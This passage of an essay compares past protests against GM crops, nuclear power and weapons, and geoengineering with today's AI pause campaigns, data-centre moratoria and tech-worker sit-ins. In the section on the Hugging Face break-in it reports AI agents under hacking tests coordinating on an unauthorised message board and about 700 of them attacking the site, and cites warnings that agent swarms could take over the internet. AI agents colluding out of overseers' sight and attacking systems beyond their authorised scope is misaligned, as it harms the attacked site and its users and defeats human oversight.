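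The campaign's role in the national ban is harder to judge. By 2007 French farmers were growing about 22,000 hectares of MON810, an insecticidal maize from Monsanto and the only GM crop they could legally plant. After a public consultation that autumn, President Nicolas Sarkozy's government promised to suspend its cultivation, then hesitated. On 3 January 2008 Bové and 15 others began a hunger strike, and nine days later the government announced the suspension. Grassroots International's *Victory for Anti-GMO Campaign in Europe* (2008) celebrated this as the strikers' achievement. The strike did make the government act, but on a promise it had already made to a public that largely agreed with the strikers. Years of crop-pulling had helped put the issue on the agenda before the government made that promise.

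EU law required France to justify its ban with evidence of an urgent and serious risk, and in 2011 the country's highest administrative court ruled that the government had not done so. Ministers imposed a second ban, the court overturned that too, and in 2014 parliament outlawed GM maize. The following year the EU let countries refuse GM crops without proving a risk, and 17 of them did.

### Is pulling up plants nonviolent?

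The reapers' actions nearly fit Rawls's definition of civil disobedience, unless damaging property counts as violence. The British night raids did not fit it, because the raiders hid. Strangers moving around a field in the dark can also frighten a farmer's family, even if they mean no harm.

Activists disagreed about whether destroying crops was compatible with nonviolence. In 1999, Greenpeace's British director and 27 others destroyed a GM crop in Norfolk. A jury later acquitted them, but Greenpeace offices in other countries thought the action had compromised the organisation's commitment to nonviolence. Doherty and Hayes suggest that campaigners in France avoided this problem partly by speaking of "civic" instead of "civil" disobedience.

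The reapers argued that the plants themselves were the danger. Maize pollen blows into neighbouring fields, so an organic farmer next to a trial could lose the right to call a crop GM-free. On this view, removing the plants is closer to preventing contamination than to vandalism. The argument is much weaker for the experimental vines that activists destroyed at a public research institute in Colmar in 2010, because the researchers were removing the flowers to prevent any spread.

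Many of the trials were meant to look for harm, so people who say that nobody has tested a crop properly are in an awkward position when they destroy the tests. The reapers reply that they accept GM research in laboratories and object only to research in open fields, but a laboratory can't show what a crop does to the insects and weeds on a farm.

### Why the United States did not stop

American activists had begun earlier. In 1987 scientists in California prepared the first authorised outdoor tests of genetically altered bacteria, which they hoped would protect crops from frost. The night before the spraying at one site, intruders pulled up most of the strawberry plants, and others later uprooted potatoes at a second site. The researchers replanted and carried on. Opponents had caused a far longer delay through the courts. In 1984 the campaigner Jeremy Rifkin won an order blocking one of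 the tests until officials had properly studied its environmental effects.

When European activists tried to bring their campaign to the United States in 1999, about half of American soybeans were already genetically modified. Farmers liked them, regulators had settled their approach, and the country had not had a BSE crisis. In 2000 campaigners found StarLink, a maize approved only for animal feed, in taco shells. Companies recalled hundreds of products, but even then the government didn't halt other GM crops.

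The two political systems also gave opponents different opportunities. In the EU, a campaign that won over a few of the fifteen governments could hold up approvals for all of them. American campaigners had to persuade a federal government that wanted to export GM grain. They had more success with companies. Monsanto gave up its GM potato in 2001 after McDonald's and other large buyers refused it, and it shelved GM wheat in 2004 when foreign customers threatened to buy elsewhere. American food companies, like European ones, gave in to campaigners when they could easily find a substitute.

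### The Cambridge pause of 1976

An American city once halted genetic research without anyone breaking the law. In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for work on recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. Two Harvard biologists, Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald, warned that dangerous bacteria might escape. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had feuded with the university for years, supported them.

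After two crowded hearings, the Cambridge city council voted for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, then extended it. It appointed a board of local residents, who spent months questioning scientists on both sides. The board recommended letting the research go ahead with somewhat stricter safeguards than the federal government required, and the council wrote them into law in February 1977. The city later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

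The council could act quickly because the laboratory was within its jurisdiction and the experts openly disagreed. In 1974, leading researchers had themselves called for a voluntary pause on some experiments. The case fits well with Kolb's finding about divided elites. But the council's pause affected two universities while scientists elsewhere kept working, and it lasted only about seven months before the research was allowed.

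### Safety and lost benefits

Most scientists think that opponents were wrong about the main danger. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed some 900 studies and found no evidence that eating the GM crops then on sale was riskier than eating conventional ones. A critic in Aspen Institute Central Europe's *Is Europe Lost for GMOs?* calls the opponents' arguments purely ideological. The critic also says that Europe lifted the moratorium after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, but the moratorium ended in 2004 and the WTO's panel did not reach its preliminary findings until 2006. The panel did find that the EU had caused undue delay.

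Some of the environmental objections to GM crops were reasonable, although the health scare was not. A commentary from the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, says that activists predicted poisonings, new allergies and "superweeds", and that "None of this has happened". The commentary is right about poisonings, but weeds that survive Roundup have since spread across American farmland. The British farm-scale trials also found fewer wild plants and insects in fields of GM beet and rapeseed than in conventional fields, because the weedkiller worked so well.

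The moratorium did little harm to European shoppers, but it may have done more to people in poorer countries. In 2002 Zambia's government refused GM maize as food aid during a severe food shortage, partly because it feared it would lose export sales to Europe.

The most serious accusation concerns Golden Rice, which its inventors engineered to contain beta-carotene, a substance the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization estimates that a lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and that half of them die within twelve months. The inventors published their first version in 2000, but no country let farmers grow Golden Rice commercially until the Philippines did in 2021. The economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that the delay had caused the loss of about 1.4 million years of life over a decade in India alone.

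That estimate assumes the rice was ready in the early 2000s. Glenn Davis Stone, an anthropologist, and Dominic Glover, who studies agricultural development, dispute this and blame the delay mainly on plant breeding. The first version contained too little beta-carotene to do much good. A far better one followed in 2005, but in Philippine trials it yielded less than ordinary rice, and its developers did not apply for approval there until 2017. Activists destroyed a trial plot in 2013, but researchers had others. The benefit is also uncertain. In 2006 Alexander Stein and colleagues estimated that Golden Rice could reduce the harm from vitamin A deficiency in India by 9% to 59%, depending largely on how many people ate it.

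Opponents of Golden Rice aren't to blame for the years in which it didn't work, but Ingo Potrykus, one of its inventors, argues that the regulations they fought for slowed the research by adding years of tests. Opponents also directly caused some of the recent delay. In April 2024 a Philippine court revoked the permit to grow the rice after a petition from farmers' groups and Greenpeace, and if the rice works as intended, some children will go blind because of that ruling.

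### Europe's new rules on gene editing

The EU has now relaxed its GM rules for some plants made with new genomic techniques (NGTs), which let scientists make small, precise changes to a plant's own genes or add genes from plants it could breed with. The EU's highest court ruled in 2018 that plants altered by newer methods of this kind fell under the GM rules. On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament completed the adoption of a regulation that exempts many of these plants. It entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028, and until then the old rules cover every such plant, according to the European Commission.

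The regulation creates two categories. Category 1 covers plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. Once officials verify this, farmers can grow them like any other crop. Category 2 plants, which have more complex changes, will still need a risk assessment, an authorisation and a GM label. At Parliament's request, plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides cannot enter category 1 (Europe Sun, *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*). Those were the main traits of the crops that Europeans rejected in the 1990s. Crops with genes from unrelated species also stay under the old rules.

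The Commission still has to decide how developers will prove that a plant belongs in category 1. It collected comments on this in September 2026 and scheduled a conference on implementing the regulation for 3 December. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, identify other unresolved issues, including disputes over patents and the lack of a similar route for gene-edited animals and microorganisms.

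In a statement carried by EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), opponents said that Parliament had failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders. They were in a weaker position than in 1996, because there had been no recent food scandal on the scale of BSE and the technique bothers people less. In a 2010 poll about disease-resistant apples, 55% of Europeans supported adding a gene from a wild apple, but only 33% supported adding one from a bacterium or animal.

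Campaigners will also find it harder to pressure supermarkets. Seed packets must identify category 1 plants, but food made from them will carry no GM label. Shoppers who want to avoid this food will have to buy organic, because organic farmers may not use these plants.

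## How far the historical record carries over to AI

Many governments fear that going without AI would let a rival dominate them, which few feared about nuclear reactors or GM crops, though both were worth billions. Investors also expect to earn far more from AI than Monsanto earned from seeds. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argues in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that technologies with so many uses have always spread eventually. A commenter on Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism* (2023) thinks AI is "more like railroads" than like GM crops, and that campaigners could easily learn the wrong lessons from their past successes.

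It is hard to think of a technology protesters have restrained that mattered as much to both investors and generals as AI does. But nuclear weapons mattered at least as much to generals, and protesters had some success against them.

### The Semipalatinsk test site

The Soviet military carried out 456 nuclear tests over forty years at Semipalatinsk, in the Kazakh steppe, according to Kassenova (2011). In February 1989, two underground tests leaked radioactive material. Later that month the poet Olzhas Suleimenov, who was running for the new Soviet parliament, dropped his script on television to talk about the leaks. Two days later, 5,000 people met in the Kazakh capital and founded the Nevada-Semipalatinsk movement, named in solidarity with protesters at the American test site in Nevada. More than a million people signed its petition within days, according to the Global Nonviolent Action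 Database's *Kazakhs stop nuclear testing*.

The Nevada movement's leaders had never organised a mass protest. Rozsa's *The Nevada Movement* describes how Yeshua Moser, an American trainer in nonviolent direct action, flew in to help them prepare an occupation at the test site that August. About 50,000 people came, and many threw stones towards the site, a Kazakh custom for driving away evil.

The army set off another explosion on 19 October, while coal miners in Karaganda were on strike. The miners already wanted an end to testing, and they now warned that every major enterprise in the republic would stop work if there was one more test. The Soviet government admitted that it had cancelled 11 of the 18 tests planned for 1989 because of the movement. No more tests took place at Semipalatinsk, and Kazakhstan closed the site on 29 August 1991.

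Protesters helped to stop part of a superpower's nuclear weapons programme, mainly by disruption, but the Soviet leadership may not have needed much persuading. Mikhail Gorbachev had already suspended all Soviet tests from August 1985 until the end of 1986, well before the Kazakh protests, according to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*. The country could also stop testing without giving up any of its tens of thousands of warheads.

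The Soviet state was also falling apart. Kazakhstan closed the nuclear test site eight days after a coup against Gorbachev collapsed. *Kazakhstan Marks 36 Years Since the Last Nuclear Test at the Polygon* (Sorbello and Fisk, 2025) calls the closure an easy political win for the republic's leader, Nursultan Nazarbayev. Activists complain that he has taken the credit ever since.

Stopping nuclear tests in one place also encouraged officials to hold them somewhere else. Soviet legislators suggested relying more on Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago, and the military carried out its last test there in October 1990. The Kazakh activists had opposed shifting the harm to other people and had formed a joint committee with opponents of testing in the Arctic.

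Evangelista (1995), in *The paradox of state strength*, found that disarmament campaigners had considerable influence on Soviet policy in the 1980s but became less effective after 1989, even though they were freer to campaign. The leader of a centralised government is hard to reach, but few people can block a policy once the leader supports it. If that is also true of China, a small number of well-connected Chinese scientists might influence AI policy there more than a large protest could.

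### The nuclear freeze

In the early 1980s the American freeze campaign asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Several million people signed its petitions, and voters in nine states backed it in referendums. The campaign relied mostly on lawful protest, so it is better evidence about PauseAI's methods than about Stop AI's.

President Ronald Reagan's officials took the nuclear freeze campaign very seriously. According to Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, set up a group from across the government to oppose the campaign and told its members to make at least four public appearances each within thirty days. Reagan also changed his language. In April 1982 he told people who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you", though in November he claimed that Soviet agents had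 instigated the freeze movement.

Congress paid for only 50 of the 200 MX missiles that the administration wanted, and senators demanded serious arms talks in return for funding even those. In 1981 Reagan proposed eliminating a whole class of missiles from Europe. Some of his officials expected the Soviet Union to refuse, and one of them told a European campaigner that "we got the idea from your banners". Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to eliminate the missiles when they signed the INF Treaty in 1987.

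George H. W. Bush gave a different explanation in 1992, saying that the government had ignored the freeze campaign and that "peace through strength" had worked. Wittner's evidence against this is good because much of it comes from Reagan's own officials, who had no reason to flatter their opponents. By their account, protest changed what the administration said and offered. The treaty also needed a Soviet leader who wanted one, and Western protesters did not put Gorbachev in power. They may have influenced him, since he told colleagues in February 1987 that a key concession was a response to public opinion around the world. In *Unarmed Forces*, Evangelista argues more broadly that activists influenced Soviet leaders, though he acknowledges that many observers think their influence was negligible.

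The United States and the Soviet Union kept building nuclear weapons despite the nuclear freeze campaign, and Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze, lost 49 states in the 1984 presidential election.

The freeze campaign offers PauseAI some encouragement, because it also wanted both sides to stop together, and rivalry with Moscow did not make that demand hopeless. But inspectors can count missiles, whereas a data centre training a dangerous model may look the same from outside as one that streams films. Missiles also had no commercial customers. Neither Semipalatinsk nor the freeze shows what happens when a technology is both vital to a country's power and very profitable.

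### A balloon that never flew

Protesters won much more easily against SCoPEx, a Harvard University experiment in geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). The researchers wanted to release a small amount of reflective particles high in the atmosphere to study whether they could cool the Earth. They planned a first balloon flight over northern Sweden in 2021 to test the equipment, without releasing any particles.

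That February the Saami Council, which represents an Indigenous people of the region, joined Swedish environmental groups in a letter demanding that Harvard cancel the project. About a month later the project's advisory committee put the flight on hold. (Harrison dates the letter to 2022, which must be a slip because the hold came earlier.) Harvard abandoned SCoPEx in 2024.

The project was small, nobody stood to lose much money, and a university cares what Indigenous groups and environmentalists think of it. Private experimenters were harder to deter. In 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets released particles from balloons in Mexico, though each flight carried less than ten grams of sulphur. Harrison infers that the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when he thinks universities dominated the research.

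### Harrison's estimates

Charlie Harrison, who had taken part in AI protests, wrote two studies in 2023 that seem to be the first serious attempts to compare AI with technologies that earlier protesters opposed. He thinks electricity and the printing press are poor comparisons because individual tinkerers developed them, whereas a few very rich companies are building AI while the United States and China compete.

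Harrison looks for technologies shaped by forces similar to those shaping AI. He asks who was developing each one, how valuable it was to researchers, companies and governments, and what the public would lose without it. He also compares people's reasons for wanting restraint: whether they feared a present or future danger, whether it could be catastrophic, and whether a "warning shot" had already demonstrated it.

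He spent two to five hours on each case, but 70 to 80 hours researching his separate study of GM crops, for which he also surveyed six historians. The table gives his estimates of how much protest raised the probability of each outcome.

| Outcome | Increase due to protest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| UK adopts stronger climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Harvard's SCoPEx cancelled | 30–60 |
| European moratorium on GM crops | 30–50 |
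| Reagan moves towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| SPICE, a British geoengineering test, cancelled | 10–30 |
| Germany phases out nuclear power | 10–30 |
| First national bans on CFCs, which damage the ozone layer | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan gives up its nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Nuclear treaties that followed the freeze campaign | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandons its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 |

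For example, if SCoPEx had a 30% chance of being cancelled without protest, Harrison's range implies that protest raised that chance to between 60% and 90%.

These numbers are educated guesses, and nobody can rerun history to check them. Harrison first measured the effect of protest by subtracting the chance of each outcome without protest from 100%, which assumes that protest made the outcome certain. He changed the definition after a commenter pointed out that this exaggerates the effect.

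A few hours per case also leaves room for mistakes. Harrison writes that Italy never introduced nuclear power, although it ran reactors until the late 1980s. He also writes that Reagan accused the freeze movement of serving Moscow and later said "I'm with you", but Wittner's dates put the friendlier remark first. Harrison warns that he may have misread some cases, and his rough ordering of them is more believable than any single figure. For example, protest plausibly did more to stop a balloon flight than to bring about an arms treaty.

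A bigger problem is selection bias. Harrison looked for cases in which protest might have worked, so his list can't show how often it fails. If campaigners had tried to stop fifty technologies and succeeded with five, someone who studied only those five could learn a lot about how campaigns win but wouldn't find out that 90% of them fail.

The failures are easy to find. The Luddites smashed textile machines in England from 1811, and Parliament responded by making it a capital crime. British campaigners have marched against their country's nuclear weapons since the 1950s, and Britain still has them. In October 1983 hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated in several European capitals against new American missiles, which began to arrive the next month. (The INF Treaty removed those missiles a few years later, so whether that campaign failed depends on when you ask.)

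Selection can also hide successes. Another commenter suggested that when protesters stop a technology early, people later assume it would never have worked and forget the protest. That assumption is sometimes right. The US Senate ended funding for the Boeing 2707, a supersonic airliner, in 1971 after more than 30 groups had lobbied against it, but the aircraft also had severe technical problems and rapidly rising costs.

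### The nuclear factors applied to AI

Kolb found that movements against nuclear power did best where elites were divided and the public opposed the technology. Open institutions helped once a country had started building reactors. His findings can't predict what will happen to AI, but they give some idea of which of these conditions its opponents have.

The AI industry is more divided than the nuclear industry ever was. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another on 12 September 2026. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz 2026). Four days after the endorsements, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*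 (ABC News 2026) described a split over whether companies should coordinate a slowdown. No utility executive of the 1970s asked for fewer reactors because they might kill everyone. But endorsing a slowdown is easy, and two months later Anthropic was selling shares to the public.

President Trump has opposed a slowdown because he thinks it would help China. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. In early November he said he didn't mind guardrails, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

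Kolb measured elite division by the positions of political parties, and by that standard AI's opponents are much worse off. Both parties contain critics of the industry, and data centres became an issue in several of the 2026 midterm races, but voters don't see a clear choice between the parties on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 23% of Americans trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. So far, AI's opponents don't pose the kind of electoral threat that the West German Greens did.

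Public opinion is more favourable to the protesters. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, compared with slightly fewer than half for competing with China. A Quinnipiac poll that month found that 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Our World in Data, 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*).

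The share of people who say AI is moving "too fast" is 29 points larger than the share who don't. Among Kolb's 18 countries, only Norway had a larger margin against nuclear power, and the American margin was 1 point. But this comparison makes public support for the AI protesters look stronger than it is. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may still use it every day and want more of it, so that view is not equivalent to opposing a reactor. The figures also don't show how many people would change their vote over the issue.

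American institutions give opponents of AI many chances to object, but mostly to the construction of data centres. A data centre needs land, power and local permits, so residents can fight it at hearings and in court, much as people fought the reactors at Seabrook. Opponents of a reactor could also challenge its safety before it began operating. American law requires no licence to train an AI model, so a company can start a training run without a comparable safety hearing.

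It has long been too late for a country to drop AI as cheaply as Denmark or Ireland dropped nuclear power. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend more than $600 billion between them that year, mostly on data centres. Financially, AI looks more like nuclear power in the United States or West Germany.

The comparison favours the protesters in some ways. A data centre that can't train a more powerful model can still run the existing ones, whereas a reactor that can't run is worthless. AI chips also go out of date within a few years, so a company that stopped buying them would have much less money tied up in old equipment than the owner of a forty-year-old power station. But investors have paid for growth, so a pause might wipe out much of the companies' share value even if the buildings remained useful.

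How far the historical record carries over to AI depends most on whether AI development can move abroad. A town that stops a nearby reactor is safe from its fallout even if the reactor is built in Shanghai instead. If AI is as dangerous as the protesters believe, a model trained in another country could still kill them. Partial success may therefore achieve less against AI than it did against nuclear power. Stopping three of five planned reactors achieves 60% of a movement's goal, while stopping three of five AI companies may only change which company finishes first.

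AI development halted in one country could move to another. The scarcity of advanced chips makes this harder than moving ordinary software development, but it would not stop a government that already had enough chips. This is why PauseAI wants a treaty, which needs support well beyond the United States. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* surveyed 32 countries and found people in Europe and North America more nervous about AI, and people in Asia and Latin America more excited.

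### Whether the Hugging Face break-in was a trigger event

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards.

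A warning shot shows that a technology can be dangerous, but that alone doesn't make it a trigger event, and there is little evidence that this one changed public opinion. The best test would be to compare answers to the same poll question from just before and just after July, but the AP-NORC and Quinnipiac figures don't allow that. A YouGov poll in July 2023 found 46% of Americans concerned that AI could cause human extinction, compared with Quinnipiac's 73% in 2026, but the questions differed and a lot happened in those three years.

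The break-in at Hugging Face did not lead to mass protests either. Far fewer people came to the September rally in San Francisco than to the July march. This isn't very surprising, since the attack injured nobody and is hard to picture, whereas Chernobyl made people afraid to give their children milk.

The break-in probably had more effect on people inside the industry. Two months later, Amodei warned about swarms of agents, describing something very like a larger version of the same attack. But his call for a slowdown also came a few days after Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, so we can't attribute it entirely to the break-in.

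### What has changed since 2023

Several of Harrison's reasons for optimism no longer hold. He expected AI companies to spend less than what went on climate lobbying, which was more than £150 million a year, and thought the biotechnology industry had probably outspent them too. Leading the Future alone has since launched with more than $100 million for American elections. He put Anthropic's value at about $5 billion, but by February 2026 investors valued it at $380 billion. He also argued that AI would be easier to restrain than fossil fuels because far fewer people depended on it, but ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025.

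His main reason for pessimism has weakened as well. In his study of GM crops, he concluded that an AI pause was unlikely in the short term, chiefly because it had almost no political allies. Since then, US senator Bernie Sanders has called for a national moratorium on new data centres, a member of the European Parliament has told PauseAI that she shares its position, and the heads of the leading AI companies have asked to go slower. Most of these allies lack the power to impose a pause, whereas the five governments that blocked GM crops in 1999 could do so with their votes in Brussels.

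Harrison's doubts about money still hold. Countries could agree to phase out CFCs partly because DuPont, a leading producer, came to support the 1987 treaty once it expected to profit from selling substitutes. No AI company has a safer product that it would rather sell than its most powerful models.

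## What protest has changed in AI so far

Protest has helped to stop or delay many American data centres and has won a few concessions from technology companies. There is no good evidence that it has changed any law on how companies train advanced AI.

To credit a protest with a result, we need to know what the protesters demanded, what changed afterwards and what else could explain the change. Results also differ in kind. Suppose students block the door of a company that sells AI software to a police force. If the news covers them, they have won attention. If the company cancels the contract, they have changed a company decision, which its next chief executive could reverse. If the city bans such software, they have changed public policy, which binds every company that might want the contract.

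### Data centres stopped or delayed

Campaigns against data centres have had the largest measurable effects of any protest against the AI industry. Most people in these campaigns worry about electricity bills, water and noise, and few mention losing control of AI.

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, publishes the most widely quoted figures on data center projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. It found at least 48 in 2025, worth $156 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* lists 75, worth about $130 billion, for the first three months of 2026. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports 45, worth $68 billion, for the next three months. By then Data Center Watch had identified 843 opposition groups, at least one in every state except Hawaii.

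Relae, a climate company that counts only cancellations, found that community opposition stopped 16 projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) puts the investment halted that quarter at $64 billion. Data Center Watch's count of 45 projects also includes delays, so Relae's lower figure doesn't mean that opposition faded.

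These figures probably overstate what opponents achieved. Developers often announce more projects than they can build, and a project that lost a zoning vote may have had no electricity supply anyway. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) describes a forecast that up to half of the data centres due worldwide in 2026 could be late, partly because of shortages of power and grid equipment. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the industry, disputes claims of mass delay. Its forecast of what the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% in six months.

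Opponents can also win a local vote and still fail to stop a data centre. Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but the developer sued, and Fortune reports that construction began within weeks of the vote. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* describes other developers who went to court over local refusals, some successfully.

### Local and state moratoria

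Chang (2026) reported in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* that US communities had passed more than 300 data center bans or moratoria between 2023 and June 2026, the vast majority in 2026. By October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had one, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Both totals come from news organisations, not an official register.

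Many of the moratoria have not stopped anything yet. Boise, Idaho, imposed one in November although nobody had applied to build a very large data centre there (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Harpersville, Alabama, did the same after developers had approached its neighbours (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*). Kolb found that countries gave up nuclear power most easily before they had built any reactors, and towns seem to find data centres easiest to refuse at the same stage. The bans are also mostly in metropolitan areas, while more of the new facilities are going to rural ones (Tilton, 2026, *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*).

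SemiAnalysis checked the affected projects one by one. Excluding a statewide freeze in Texas, it found about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity in areas with moratoria but expected delays to only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* compares this with the 38 gigawatts due to open in 2027, so the delayed projects equal about 6% of that year's growth. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026), in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan*, explain that most of the other projects already had legal protection or would not need the suspended approval until after the moratorium expired.

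State governments can have a much larger effect. In June 2026 New York's legislature passed a data centre moratorium by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly. Governor Kathy Hochul first said data centres were a matter for local governments, but then changed her position (Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction*). On 14 July she ordered the country's first state-wide pause, which suspends environmental permits for up to a year for data centres that use at least 50 megawatts (Brookings). The legislature's bill would have applied above 20 megawatts and required public hearings before future permits (Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026)).

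In a statement, Hochul explained the order by pointing to utility bills and natural resources (Brown, *New York governor orders first statewide data center moratorium*). New York also had fairly little to lose from the pause, because it had almost no large data centres (Izaguirre, 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*). Maine's legislature had passed a moratorium earlier in the year, but the governor vetoed it because it didn't exempt a project that local people wanted.

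Texas matters far more to the industry. Its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of data centres' grid connections in August 2026 and froze state environmental permits for them in September. Barkin and colleagues expect almost 30% of new American capacity in 2028 to be in Texas, and called a long freeze there the biggest risk to their forecast. Abbott then lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a moratorium until the state passed laws to protect residents.

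After the midterms, Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*, counted nine states whose governor or governor-elect had imposed or promised a pause. Those states have 41% of the country's planned data centre capacity. Most of the candidates promised to pause only until new rules were ready, and data centres already under construction are less exposed. Other governors have avoided a pause, including Maryland's Wes Moore, who proposed regulations instead (Willis and Wintrode (2026), in *Facing data center backlash, Moore lays out a plan*).

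### Votes and hearings, or disobedience?

Opponents of data centres achieved most of this lawfully, by signing petitions, speaking at planning hearings and voting. According to Greenwood, Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, found that voters had decided 47 local measures on data centres in 2026 by 4 November, and that 46 results favoured tighter control. The city and state pauses described above came from council votes and governors' orders, and there is no sign that a blockade forced any of them. The published totals don't separate lawful opposition from disobedience, so the exact share achieved lawfully is unknown.

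Police arrested three people at a council meeting about a data centre in Port Washington, Wisconsin, in December 2025, though the arrests were over disorder in the room. Residents had more influence the following spring, when they passed a referendum giving voters a say over large tax breaks for developers.

The ballot measures are strong evidence of public pressure because each was almost entirely about data centres. The governors' races are weaker evidence because Democrats won across the country in November, and some of the new governors might have won whatever they had promised about data centres. In September, Data Center Watch found only limited evidence that the issue consistently decided elections.

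Companies have also made concessions. Amazon and Google have started to give up the non-disclosure agreements that kept local officials from discussing planned projects, and some developers now offer credits towards household electricity bills. Barkin and colleagues think that several such changes would have happened anyway.

Protest has so far done little to slow the development of advanced AI, because companies can keep training models in their existing data centres and build new ones in places with less opposition. A freeze on new data centres in Texas that lasted through the 2027 legislative session could noticeably reduce the computing power that American companies add in 2028. That would be a victory for the AI safety movement, although most of the people responsible for the freeze wanted something else.

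### Sit-ins by technology workers

Workers have an advantage over outside protesters because their employer needs them. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. They broke no law. That June, Google told staff at a meeting that it would not renew the contract. Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, reportedly said there that the backlash had been terrible for the company, which suggests the protest influenced the decision. Google also promised not to design AI for weapons. But other contractors took over the work, and Google dropped the promise in February 2025.

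On 16 April 2024, members of a campaign called No Tech for Apartheid occupied Google's offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. They wanted Google to leave Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government. Police arrested nine people. Google kept the contract and dismissed about 50 employees, 28 of them the day after the protest. Some of those dismissed said they had only been watching.

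Microsoft faced a similar campaign, No Azure for Apartheid, which wanted it to end all its work for the Israeli military. The company dismissed employees who disrupted its events in spring 2025, and in May it said it had found no evidence that the military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The main events after that were:

- On 6 August, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers on a huge scale.
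- On 15 August, Microsoft announced an outside review.
- On 20 August, police arrested 18 people at a protest on its campus in Redmond, Washington.
- On 26 August, seven people occupied the office of Brad Smith, the company's president.
- On 25 September, Microsoft cut off the unit's access to some cloud storage and AI services, but kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

Microsoft began its review before the August occupations, so they can't have caused it, and months of earlier protest had led to dismissals but no cut-off. When Smith announced the decision, he thanked the Guardian for its reporting, but thanking people who had occupied Microsoft's offices would have invited more occupations. The occupations took place during the review and could have hurried it or made it harder for Microsoft to do nothing. Some of the reporting relied on leaked documents, and a visible campaign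 among staff may encourage leaks.

Google's workers also occupied offices, but without a comparable exposé, and got nothing. This suggests that the reporting on Microsoft mattered more than the occupations. But the difference may also be due to the companies' contracts. The Guardian later reported that the terms of Nimbus forbid Google and Amazon from cutting Israel off, even for breaking their usual rules, whereas Microsoft could enforce its ban on mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft's internal messages from that August would be much better evidence than a comparison of two companies. For now, the most likely explanation is that Microsoft would not have acted without the reporting, and that the occupations added some pressure. Microsoft's decision may have had little practical effect, because the unit had reportedly moved the data elsewhere within days of the Guardian's article.

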